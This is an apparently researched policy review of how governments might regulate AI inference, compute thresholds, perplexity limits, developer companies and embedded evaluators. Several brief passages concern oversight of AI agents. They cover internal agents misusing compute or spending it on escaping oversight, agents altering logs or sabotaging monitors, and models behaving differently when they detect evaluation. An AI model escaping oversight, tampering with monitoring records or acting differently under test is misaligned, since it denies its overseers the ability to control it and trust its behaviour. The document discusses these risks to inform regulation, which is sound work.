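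That compromise works only if the models already in use are safe to run. The draft mainly restricts training. Scher and colleagues say governments will have to control inference too once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research.

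## The case for regulating inference

A trained model is a set of stored numbers that can't help or harm anyone until someone runs it. Rules on training and chips take effect before anyone knows who will use a model or why, which only starts to become clear at inference. The same model may summarise a patient's notes for one customer and write a fraudulent email for another, and its training record is the same in both cases.

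Inference also affects what a model can do, because a developer or customer can often get better answers by using more compute for each one. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that if performance comes increasingly from inference, it matters less who holds a model's parameters and more who can get the compute to run it. Yet *Beyond Training* finds no duty on inference in the European, American and British instruments it compares. The European Commission counts the inference that generates synthetic data, but only as part of training.

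Frontier training takes place in a few countries, and *Beyond Training* concludes that inference is the only layer at which much of the world has effective leverage. A government without large data centres can't cap a training run in Texas, but it can set conditions on an AI service that its citizens use.

Mistakes in regulating inference are also easier to correct than mistakes in regulating training. Anthropic's usage policy allows the company to slow, suspend or end a customer's access, and it could restore a wrongly suspended account within a day. A mistaken ban on a training run may never be discovered.

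### Capacity, heavy users and content

A government could regulate the total compute available to run models, the amount each user consumes, or what users ask models to do. Each option requires different evidence and relates to different harms.

| Target | Evidence needed | Harm it could reveal or limit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total inference capacity | Number and speed of chips | Harm that grows with the number of copies, such as mass automated fraud | Who runs the copies and why |
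| One user's consumption | Tokens or chip-hours for each customer | Large hidden projects, such as unauthorised AI research | Harm from a few short answers; users with many accounts |
| Content of requests | Prompts and outputs | Misuse that shows in the text, such as a request for help with a weapon | Harmful projects split into innocent-looking requests |

Total computing capacity determines how quickly a new model can affect the world. Once a company has trained a model, it can use the same chips to run many copies at once. Ord cites an estimate of "millions" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If each copy needed 100 times as much inference compute to perform equally well, the company could run only a hundredth as many. The first systems to match human workers might then cost more than the workers, which would give officials and safety researchers time to study the systems before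 they were widely used.

Capacity does not reveal intent, and one user's consumption reveals little about it. Suppose someone asks the model from earlier examples, which has 200 billion active parameters, for help with a weapon, and the exchange takes 5,000 tokens. At 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, that is 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or about ten seconds' work for one H100 at 20% utilisation. Metering compute would not single out this exchange, but it would immediately flag a software company that ran a thousand agents for a month, although the company might be doing nothing wrong.

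### Flagging unusually large use

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) suggests that regulators monitor heavy compute use by counting all the compute that goes into a model's development and deployment, not just its pretraining. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft would track the compute used for inference and report it when it exceeded the model's training compute by a set amount. Regulators could then investigate whether the use was dangerous. Providers wouldn't report authorised use or use by a trusted party.

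Caputo gives no figure for the level and doesn't specify whether providers would add up all customers' use or count each customer separately. If they added up all use, the example model would reach its training compute after 45 trillion tokens, which a busy service might process in 45 days. The regulator would then receive reports on nearly every popular model and learn little from them except which models were popular.

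Counting customers separately would have the opposite problem. According to *Beyond Training*, the highest of Anthropic's numbered customer tiers allows up to 10 million input tokens a minute. A customer who used that whole allowance continuously would process 14.4 billion tokens a day and need more than eight years to reach 45 trillion. Output tokens would shorten the time, and the largest customers may have higher limits, but a threshold low enough to catch any individual user would probably have to be a small fraction of the training compute.

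Tying the reporting threshold to training compute makes some sense, because someone who uses a very large amount of inference compute relative to training may be getting more out of the model than its developer tested for. But because the break-even point doesn't depend on a model's size, two models trained on the same data would trigger a report after the same number of tokens, even if one was ten times larger and far more capable.

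Caputo accepts that his proposal is more intrusive than checking for large training runs, because someone has to learn what the compute is for. A cloud provider currently needs to know how many chips a customer uses and for how long. To apply the rule, it would also have to know which model the chips were running and how much compute had gone into training it. Even then, it might see only the total compute used by a company such as Anthropic, whose own billing records show how much each user consumes. The rule would work better if whoever sells access to the model had to apply it.

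Caputo also doubts the method would work if dangerous uses do not need extraordinary amounts of compute. He presents it as something to look into if risks rise sharply.

### Capping the total and the rate

A much stricter proposal would limit inference directly. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) called for hard limits on the compute used to train and run neural networks, to prevent superhuman general-purpose AI. A later version, *Keep the Future Human*, was published by the Future of Life Institute. Its section *How to not build AGI* proposes caps of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total compute behind any AI output and 10²⁰ FLOP per second on the rate at which a system runs. Companies would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A system that exceeded either cap would be illegal until an international agreement raised the limit.

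The compute total defined in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* covers more than the European Commission's count. It includes every computation that could have changed the output, from preparing the data to running the model. For a distilled model, it includes the training of the larger parent model, which the Commission leaves out. When one AI output feeds into another, the count goes back to the last point where a person significantly changed the input. The rate is the compute used to produce an output divided by the time since the previous one.

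Aguirre wants both caps because the most capable systems need huge amounts of compute in training and in use. With a cap on training alone, a developer could make up for a smaller model by running it harder. With a cap on the rate alone, it could keep training better models. The two also work together on agents that operate without supervision. Each step builds on the one before, so the total keeps growing until a person intervenes. At the maximum rate, a system would use up the whole allowance in

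10²⁷ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

If training had already used half the allowance, the system could run for 58 days. The total therefore limits how much an AI system can do on its own, and the rate limits how quickly it can do it.

These limits are high. The cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 50,000 H100s, is also the level at which President Biden's order required clusters to be reported. One copy of the example model writing 100 tokens a second uses 4 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, so 2.5 million copies could run at once under the cap. Keep the Future Human concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent dangerous general AI unless the limit is quite low. For systems below the caps, Aguirre relies on licensing and strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it wasn't at fault.

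The rate cap also needs a definition of a single system. Millions of unrelated chatbot conversations pose a different risk from millions of agents working on one project. But the *Appendixes* approximate a model's rate by the speed of the whole cluster running it, which treats the two cases alike. A company could bring a popular chatbot below the cap by splitting it among separate clusters. But if agents could exchange work between clusters, splitting them up this way would defeat the cap's purpose.

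Enforcement would rely on ordinary law, with controls built into the chips as a backup. Under the plan, connected clusters faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 500 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The governor would receive data on how much the chips had computed but would not need to see the users' data or the models. Aguirre argues that this avoids mass surveillance because only a few large companies would have to take part. He admits that the rules would apply to smaller and smaller clusters as chips improved, and that better algorithms might require lower caps.

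The caps would apply to a developer's own agents as well as its customers, an advantage over rules that depend on customer accounts.

### What providers can already do

Inference providers already measure and restrict use for commercial reasons. *Beyond Training* (September 2026), by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, examines how much of this a regulator could use. It sorts twenty mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring produces evidence about use, verification shows whether that evidence is trustworthy, and enforcement restricts use.

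Ansari rated each mechanism on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". He drew on academic papers and on product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, most of it saved in May 2026. When he was unsure between two ratings, he chose the more cautious one. Fifteen mechanisms had a commercial basis in use at at least one of the four companies.

| Group | Commercial basis in use | Not yet ready |
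|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (6) | Counting tokens per request; counting reasoning and cached tokens separately; recording the region that serves a request; identifying account holders and tracing requests | Classifying the type of work; measuring energy per request |
| Verification (7) | Signing agents' tool calls; reporting capability tests; logging the sources behind answers; showing the model's reasoning | Proving which model ran, using secure hardware; mathematical proofs of inference; a certificate for each output |
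| Enforcement (7) | Licensing access; filtering outputs; restricting regions; limiting request rates; restricting agents' actions; isolating agents' tools; suspending access | None |

Token counting is the simplest monitoring mechanism. With each answer, Anthropic returns a record of how many tokens the model read, wrote, reused from stored earlier work, and used for reasoning. To find heavy users, a regulator could ask for monthly totals from these records without seeing any text.

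Providers can also trace requests to an account. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, though it keeps no data for some approved customers. These logs could help investigators after an incident. Sastry and colleagues suggest that if investigators can attribute an output to a particular model, the compute provider could shut the system down and help identify who deployed it. But people can use false identities or open many accounts.

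Records of where a request went show the region that received and routed it, not the physical chip that answered it. Proving where the request was processed would require hardware support.

Fifteen mechanisms are rated "currently deployable" because a company sells or operates the underlying technology, which does not mean a regulator could rely on it. Reports of capability tests qualify, for example, although none of the four companies offers results that an outsider can verify cryptographically. The ratings also come mostly from one person. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed exactly on five and gave a rating one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted for less than large ones and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Both values are imprecise because they are based on only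 seven mechanisms.

The mechanisms work best against ordinary users. Ansari tested each one against four kinds of adversary (developers, deployers, users, and people who modify a model by training it further) with low, medium or state-level resources. Of the twenty mechanisms, thirteen were adequate against a user with low resources, six against a user with medium resources, and only three against a user with state-level resources.

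None of the mechanisms was adequate against a state-level deployer, which could run models on its own infrastructure and bypass the companies' meters and filters. Seventeen were inadequate, and the other three, secure hardware, signed tool calls and rate limits, gave partial protection, though a state might compromise the keys behind the first two. The mechanisms could therefore support domestic rules on commercial services, but a treaty between rivals would also need controls on hardware.

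Even cooperative companies are hard to regulate uniformly. Amazon sells a configurable output filter, Anthropic enforces its own policy on its servers, OpenAI offers a separate tool that customers can choose to call, and Google lets customers set thresholds for several categories of harm. A law that only required "output filtering" could lead to four different levels of protection.

### Agents inside the developer

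Rules for customer accounts don't apply when a developer runs thousands of agents on its own models, because there is no customer to identify or bill. The developer can also switch off its own filters. *Beyond Training* gives sixty ratings that treat the developer as the adversary, and 45 of them are "not applicable".

Internal deployment could also matter long before it used much compute. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agents on the example model, each writing 50 tokens a second. Writing those tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s at 20% utilisation. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Real agents also read a great deal, so they would need more chips, but they could still use only a small share of the company's compute. A regulator would have to ask what the agents were doing as well as how much compute they used.

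*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers be able to detect internal agents that seriously misuse compute, for example by starting unauthorised training runs or spending large amounts of inference on ways to escape oversight. This is a goal for when a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. The recommendations were drawn up after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries.

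Clymer and colleagues' second goal is for developers to promptly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models that only their own staff use. Developers should be doing this by the time AI agents could rapidly bring AI to catastrophic capabilities, for instance within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the compute of a frontier training run. When the paper was written, the American and British institutes that test AI models had no mechanism for tracking internally deployed ones.

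The law has begun to address internal use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to a legal analysis by Pistillo, cited in *Beyond Training*, the EU's AI Act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions. *Beyond Training* adds that the Act's duties remain undeveloped for inference.

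A fuller duty to report internal deployment, building on the workshop's recommendations, could require a company to state:

- Which models it runs internally, including unreleased ones, and when it began to use each.
- How much compute its agents use for research, for generating training data and for other work.
- What agents can do without human approval, such as starting a training run.
- How the models perform on tests of dangerous abilities, how much of the company's code they write and how long the tasks they complete would take a person.
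- Any incidents in which agents used compute without permission, and how the company responded.
- How it would restrict the agents or shut them down.

The reports would have to be frequent, since a yearly one could arrive after the models it described were obsolete. They would also need some outside check. A cloud provider could confirm total chip-hours but not how they were split between purposes, and the company's own logs might be unreliable if the agents could alter them. Clymer and colleagues want monitoring tools that can withstand sabotage by the models, and suggest that governments also interview or survey technical staff.

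Reporting would not slow internal research. A government could limit that research by capping the compute for internal agents or by adopting the AI Futures Project's rule against using new models for AI research. Clymer and colleagues mention compute limits on experiments, but they present them as a way for developers to control their agents. They also think governments might need new legal powers to intervene quickly when a report reveals a serious danger.

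### Privacy and the number of requests

The main objection to monitoring inference is that it can become a way to monitor people. Requests to a chatbot may reveal someone's illness, debts or political views, whereas a training run reveals a company's plans. *Beyond Training* compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications, and finds it unresolved whether existing privacy laws allow as much monitoring as effective enforcement would require. Caputo warns that a government with detailed control over a technology people use every day could abuse it.

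Companies already do some of this monitoring. Google stores prompts and responses for 60 days when customers use certain powerful models through its cloud, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, regardless of the model developer's own policy. A law could leave this monitoring to companies and require them to report only serious cases. But a company that faced penalties for missing a dangerous user would probably read and report more than the law required.

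Monitoring can also avoid reading content altogether. Chip counts reveal nothing about individuals, and monthly token totals for large customers reveal little. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale compute out of the rules and developing ways to monitor workloads without exposing private data. Secure hardware could in principle show which model answered a request without revealing the request, though no law yet provides a way to make companies offer this. None of these methods would catch someone who needs only a few dangerous answers. That kind of misuse is the hardest to detect from compute records, and finding it requires reading the text, which intrudes most on privacy.

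The compute reports a regulator collected from companies would also need protection. They would reveal a great deal about which companies were ahead and how, and Sastry and colleagues warn that the collection would attract commercial and foreign spies.

Officials also couldn't examine requests one by one. A provider that generates a trillion tokens a day in thousand-token answers produces a billion answers a day. A filter that wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless answers would raise about a million false alarms a day, more than the EU's evaluation unit, which had 36 people in August 2026, could review. Know-your-customer checks are easier for training, where a few identifiable customers book large jobs, than for inference, where software sends vast numbers of small requests.

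Regulators could reduce the number of reports by requiring them only for customers whose total inference use is very large. There is a precedent in financial regulation, where American businesses must file a form when they receive more than $10,000 in cash in one transaction or several related ones. Sastry and colleagues cite this rule when discussing a chip registry. An inference rule would likewise have to combine related accounts, or users would divide their work among them to stay below the threshold. Combining accounts requires better identity checks, which would undo some of the privacy gained by collecting fewer reports.

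### Models on private hardware

Rules for providers don't cover people who run models themselves. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its parameters) can run it without a provider's filters, logs or rate limits. They can also train it further to remove its refusals. Networks such as Petals divide a single request among many people's computers, so there may be no single operator to hold responsible.

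Ord argues that if the best performance requires a lot of inference, getting a model's parameters for free is worth less, because the user still has to pay for the compute. Someone who stole or downloaded such a model would need many chips to use it on a large scale, and regulators might detect those chips through rules on hardware. But a user who wants only a few good answers could afford to spend heavily on each. Ord therefore thinks inference scaling could increase some kinds of misuse, including help with chemical or biological weapons, because more models could reach the necessary performance.

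Sastry and colleagues cite hidden copies like these as one reason to regulate development as well. If any copy of a model would be dangerous, a rule that starts at inference comes too late for the copies that have already escaped.

Supporters of regulating inference can accept this and still object to relying on development rules alone. Most models have both harmless and harmful uses, and a regulator who could act only during development would have to allow or forbid all of them together. Inference rules let the regulator permit the model and act against particular users, as long as the developer keeps the parameters secure. Once the developer releases the parameters publicly, the regulator permanently loses that option, so a government that relies on inference rules has a reason to assess a model before release.

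### The cost to beneficial use

Nearly all the benefits of AI come from inference too. A cap on total inference would restrict tutoring and medical research as well as fraud, and a limit on heavy users might hinder some of the most valuable work. Ord notes that users can spend a thousand times more compute on a hard mathematical problem than on a simple question. Any rule that treated high consumption as a warning sign would flag a team doing this.

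A reporting rule would do less damage than a cap because the team could keep working while officials asked questions. Caputo's exemption for trusted parties would spare the team even those questions, but someone would have to decide whom to trust. Large companies and established universities would find it easier to qualify than a start-up or a researcher abroad. The exemption would also have to depend on more than a user's identity, since a trusted company may be running agents that its own staff don't fully supervise.

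## The case for measuring models or companies instead of compute

Governments monitor training runs, chips and tokens because they worry about dangers such as a model that can plan a cyberattack or a company that has lost control of its own agents. Critics of compute governance would rather examine models and companies directly. Some want to test what a model can do or how well it predicts text. Others would regulate the company, regardless of which model it is building.

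### Hooker's argument against thresholds

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) concludes that the training compute thresholds adopted so far are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly.

Hooker's main evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. Over two years, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15%. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than several much smaller models, including a Llama-3 model with 8 billion. Hooker attributes the smaller models' gains to cleaner data, better training methods and distillation. She expects a new type of model to change the relationship between compute and performance again one day, as earlier ones have.

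This evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by parameter count, while the thresholds are set in FLOP. By the usual formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, as much as training a 180-billion-parameter model on about 670 billion tokens. Some of the small models may have outperformed larger ones because they used more compute than their size suggests. But the best small models kept improving, and Hooker is right that extra data can't explain the gains from all the techniques she lists. Letting a model search documents or use tools, for example, adds little or no training compute.

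She also objects that a FLOP count doesn't reflect what the compute was for. Two models with the same count are treated the same even if only one has had safety training. Each additional language a model serves requires more compute, so a threshold may penalise models for being widely useful. And a product may pass each request through several models, while the count applies to only one.

The executive order's lower threshold for biological models, 10²³ operations, shows how hard it is to choose a threshold. One model, xTrimoPGLM, used six times that much compute without being clearly more dangerous than earlier biological models. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of its training data, because the model would then be subject to the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher. Hooker complained that no government had explained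 why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

The European Commission has since answered many of her questions about what to count, but not the larger one, because researchers still can't say which abilities will appear at which level of compute. Defenders of thresholds reply that identifying models for closer scrutiny doesn't require that precision.

Hooker's alternatives are a moving threshold and an index that combines several measures of a model. The threshold would be a percentile of the models released in a given year. If developers released 200 models and the threshold was the 95th percentile, regulators would examine ten of them, however large models had become. That would suit a small office. But a percentile only ranks models against each other, so it would flag ten whether none or fifty were dangerous. It would also miss models kept for internal use, unless companies had to report them. Hooker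 opposes relying on compute alone, so the index could still include it.

### The veto of SB 1047

Two months after Hooker's essay appeared, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have covered only very large and expensive models. His veto message of September 2024 warned that this focus could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to a large model's basic functions without considering where the model was used, or whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Newsom said he wanted regulation based on evidence of what AI systems can do.

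Despite his objections to SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, which kept that bill's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations but dropped its cost test and tied some duties to a company's revenue instead. The duties changed more than the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York now require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and evaluations of their models' risks.

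### Comparing models by perplexity

In late 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring the model itself. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, so perplexity shows how far pretraining has progressed, whether through more compute or better algorithms.

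The test works on a text of N tokens. For each token, the tester records P, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The standard formula, which *understanding perplexity in language model evaluation* sets out, is

log-perplexity = −(ln P₁ + ln P₂ + … + ln P_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose the text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The log-perplexity is

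(0.693 + 1.386 + 0.223 + 0.916) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.80,

and the perplexity is about 2.24. On average, the model was as unsure as someone choosing between 2.24 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the second token a probability of 0.5 would have a log-perplexity of 0.63. Log-perplexity is the same quantity as pretraining loss, measured on text that the developer has held back from training.

OpenAI published scores for its models from GPT-3.5 onward. The third column of the table converts some of these scores into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigned to the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

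| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Unnamed model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
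| Next expected level | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Small changes in perplexity go with large changes in ability, and Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Perplexity therefore has the same weakness Hooker found in compute. The blogger thezvi also doubts how much of the jump in mathematical ability the lower perplexity explains, since many other things were improving at the same time.

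Pachocki wants developers to use the score to set common limits. They would agree on a value, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to go below it until they had reached a specific safety milestone. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They would then agree on the next limit and milestone. He expects new abilities at 0.68–0.70 but doesn't propose that range as the first limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he gives no value or date.

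A limit on perplexity would have two advantages. Developers can measure perplexity during training and stop the run when the score gets close to the limit, whereas many abilities appear only after post-training. The limit would also still work as algorithms improved. If a new method reached the same perplexity with a third of the compute, a limit on FLOP would let the developer train to a better score, but a limit on perplexity would stop the run at the same score as before. thezvi quotes a comment from a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who considers perplexity a better basis for pacing than compute for this reason.

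### What the score leaves out

Perplexity measures only pretraining. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. According to thezvi, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although OpenAI's models had learned to reason in the meantime. GPT-4.5, which was larger than GPT-5.2 but came out earlier, scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5. A limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5.2. A developer at the limit could also continue reinforcement learning indefinitely.

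Scores from different companies are hard to compare because their models may use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, and the logarithms in the formula add up to 200 for both. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens, that model's log-perplexity is 0.80. If the other splits it into 200, the score is 1.00. Dividing by the number of bytes instead of tokens, and converting to bits, gives both models a score of about 0.29 bits per byte. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested comparing different companies' models this way. Microsoft could already compare its MAI-2 Base with OpenAI's models because they use the same tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft use the test data. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

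The choice of test data is harder to fix. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A model trained mostly on medical papers might predict that code badly and still be very capable. Pachocki says the code scores of GPT-2 and GPT-3 are a poor guide to their general ability because of what they were trained on. If a high score means a company needs permission to continue, the company has a reason to leave whatever the test contains out of its training data. A test would need varied text that developers can't see, so someone else would have to hold it.

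That outsider would also need access to the model. A chatbot's answers don't show the probability it gave to every possible token, and the base model that comes out of pretraining may never leave the company. The company could also submit an older model for the test, so the outsider would have to know which models it was training.

Spacing successive limits is also difficult, because no model can predict a text perfectly and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If the lowest possible score on OpenAI's data were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error, but if it were 0.30, that step would remove only about a sixth. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the lowest possible score.

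Most of these problems matter less for monitoring than for a common limit, which has to mean the same thing at every company. thezvi points out that a company's scores are useful even if nobody can compare them with a competitor's, because they show whether that company's progress is speeding up. OpenAI's scores show a steep acceleration in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and only partly to automation.

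### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as organisations. A company would take on duties based on a feature of the company itself, such as its annual spending on AI research and development (R&D), and the duties would cover its activities as a whole. A regulator could then ask how the company protects its secrets, what its internal agents do and how it decides whether a model is safe. Those questions matter even in a year when the company trains no model above a compute threshold.

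This approach also avoids many technical disputes. Regulators don't have to decide whether generating synthetic data counts as training, or whether a model gained its abilities from pretraining or reinforcement learning. Companies already calculate revenue and R&D spending for their accounts, although they have some freedom in what they classify as research.

A spending trigger still partly measures compute. Development compute may have made up nearly half of the spending the trigger would have counted at OpenAI in 2025. As chips get cheaper, the same trigger would also apply to fewer of the companies able to do a run of a given size.

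Anthropic has proposed combining compute and financial thresholds. Its June 2026 framework, as described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and have either over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. Three hypothetical companies show how the choice of trigger matters.

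| Company | $1 billion research trigger alone | Anthropic's framework | California's extra duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory with no sales, $2 billion in research spending and a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Online retailer with $1.5 billion in research spending on product recommendations and no run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
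| Start-up with little revenue, $200 million in research spending and a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The laboratory is a problem for revenue tests, because a company that sells nothing may be developing a very powerful model for its own use. The retailer shows why a spending test may also need a technical condition. None of the three rules covers the start-up, although its model would be above the EU's threshold. Its run would cost about $35 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. Supporters of company-based rules may accept this gap in order to spare small firms, but it becomes riskier as algorithms improve and newcomers can copy more of what the leaders have learned.

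### Amodei's principles for legislation

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive published a plan that regulates both models and companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five elements that he thinks a law on frontier AI should have. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) give similar accounts of them:

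- Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
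- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- An agency would set levels of capability and the safety measures required at each, and could block a model that reached a level without them.

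The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. It is a milder version of the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Andrew Yoon of the safety organisation CivAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), thinks the proposed periods are too short to stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

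Amodei prefers capability levels to compute caps, but Diario TI notes that he proposes no threshold values. OpenAI has at least named a number that outsiders can track. A capability level relates more directly to the danger, but someone has to turn a phrase such as "can help to make a biological weapon" into a test with a pass mark.

He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they follow the rules. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but says Anthropic has so far supported only one federal bill, which would have overridden some state laws and let officials block models only to prevent imminent catastrophe.

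### Evaluators and their powers

The idea of embedded evaluators comes from banking, where government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. When Amodei first made the comparison in September, Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert at the University of Wyoming, told CNBC it was misleading. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), she said bank supervisors can stop a line of business, limit a bank's growth or replace its managers, whereas the evaluators could only investigate and report. Amodei's November principles partly address this objection by giving officials the power to block a model. Hill also said that bank supervision is expensive and has failed to prevent major collapses, and that critics often accuse supervisors of getting too close to the banks.

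thezvi reports that evaluators don't yet have access to everything an employee could see, because companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that a law could define a risk report well enough to stop an unwilling company from complying only on paper.

Even willing companies and well-informed evaluators might miss a danger. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, says that outside tests can show whether a model can perform a dangerous task. Testers may also need to see a system's instructions, tools, permissions and activity logs to judge it as a whole. Even then, a serious risk may appear only in a combination of conditions that nobody tried. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating them, which would make good behaviour in a test less informative.

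Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, also quoted by Common Dreams, argue that judging models case by case will fail because nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. Companies might then continue as before, but with official approval. This objection is stronger against using tests as permission to proceed than against testing itself. Tests can more easily justify blocking a model than clearing it, because a bad result is good evidence of danger even if a good result proves little.

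Timing is a further weakness. Amodei would require a risk assessment when training starts, but at that point the assessors would have only forecasts and results from earlier models. They could test unfinished versions during the run, although these may lack abilities that post-training will bring out.

### Finding the models to test

A law can't simply apply to every model above a certain level of capability, because nobody knows a model's level until someone tests it. The law could make all developers test their models, but that would burden thousands of harmless projects. Otherwise, it needs a simpler way to choose which models must be tested. Anthropic's June framework uses compute and money to choose, and would move to criteria based on capability later, since the compute needed for a dangerous model will probably fall. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), from the conservative site Hot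 Air, quotes a critic who says that a bill the company circulated in Congress also defines frontier models by compute, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The critic puts today's leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP.

Using perplexity has the same difficulty, since a regulator has to know whose models to score. A trigger based on the company comes closest to working without a FLOP count. It could be enough to decide who must publish safety plans, where including a few retailers by mistake would do little harm. But it gives a regulator too little information about any particular model to justify blocking one.

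Each of these measures also works only if the developer comes forward or officials already know about the project. A secret project has no published accounts, and nobody outside it can test its models, but officials might still find its chips.

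## Whether training compute still predicts capability

Every rule based on a FLOP count assumes that models trained with more compute can do more. The small models Hooker cites that beat larger ones are exceptions. How much these exceptions matter depends on what a government wants to do with the count.

A government that uses a compute threshold to choose which models to examine needs only a rough ranking, because it can tolerate some harmless models above the threshold as long as few dangerous ones fall below it. A government that bans large training runs has a harder task, because it has to name a level of compute below which a dangerous model is unlikely. Even if compute perfectly ranked this year's models by capability, the ranking wouldn't provide that level, because the compute needed for a dangerous model could still fall tenfold by next year.

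Sources that disagree about how well training compute predicts capability can still agree on using it as a first screen. *Beyond Training* calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", but still recommends compute thresholds as a first screen. Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, also want them used mainly as an initial filter. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* similarly argues that compute is an increasingly unreliable proxy for capability but has advantages that many other measures lack.

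### Compute and test scores

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the training compute of 809 language models with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Developers had released the models between October 2022 and March 2025. The comparison used the equation

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + β × log(C) + period + company + remainder

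where y is the score and C is training compute. The period term captures improvements shared by the whole field, the company term captures a developer's own methods, and the remainder is whatever is peculiar to one model. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.79 to the left-hand side. A model that scored 50% would therefore score about 69% if the same company had trained it in the same period with ten times the compute.

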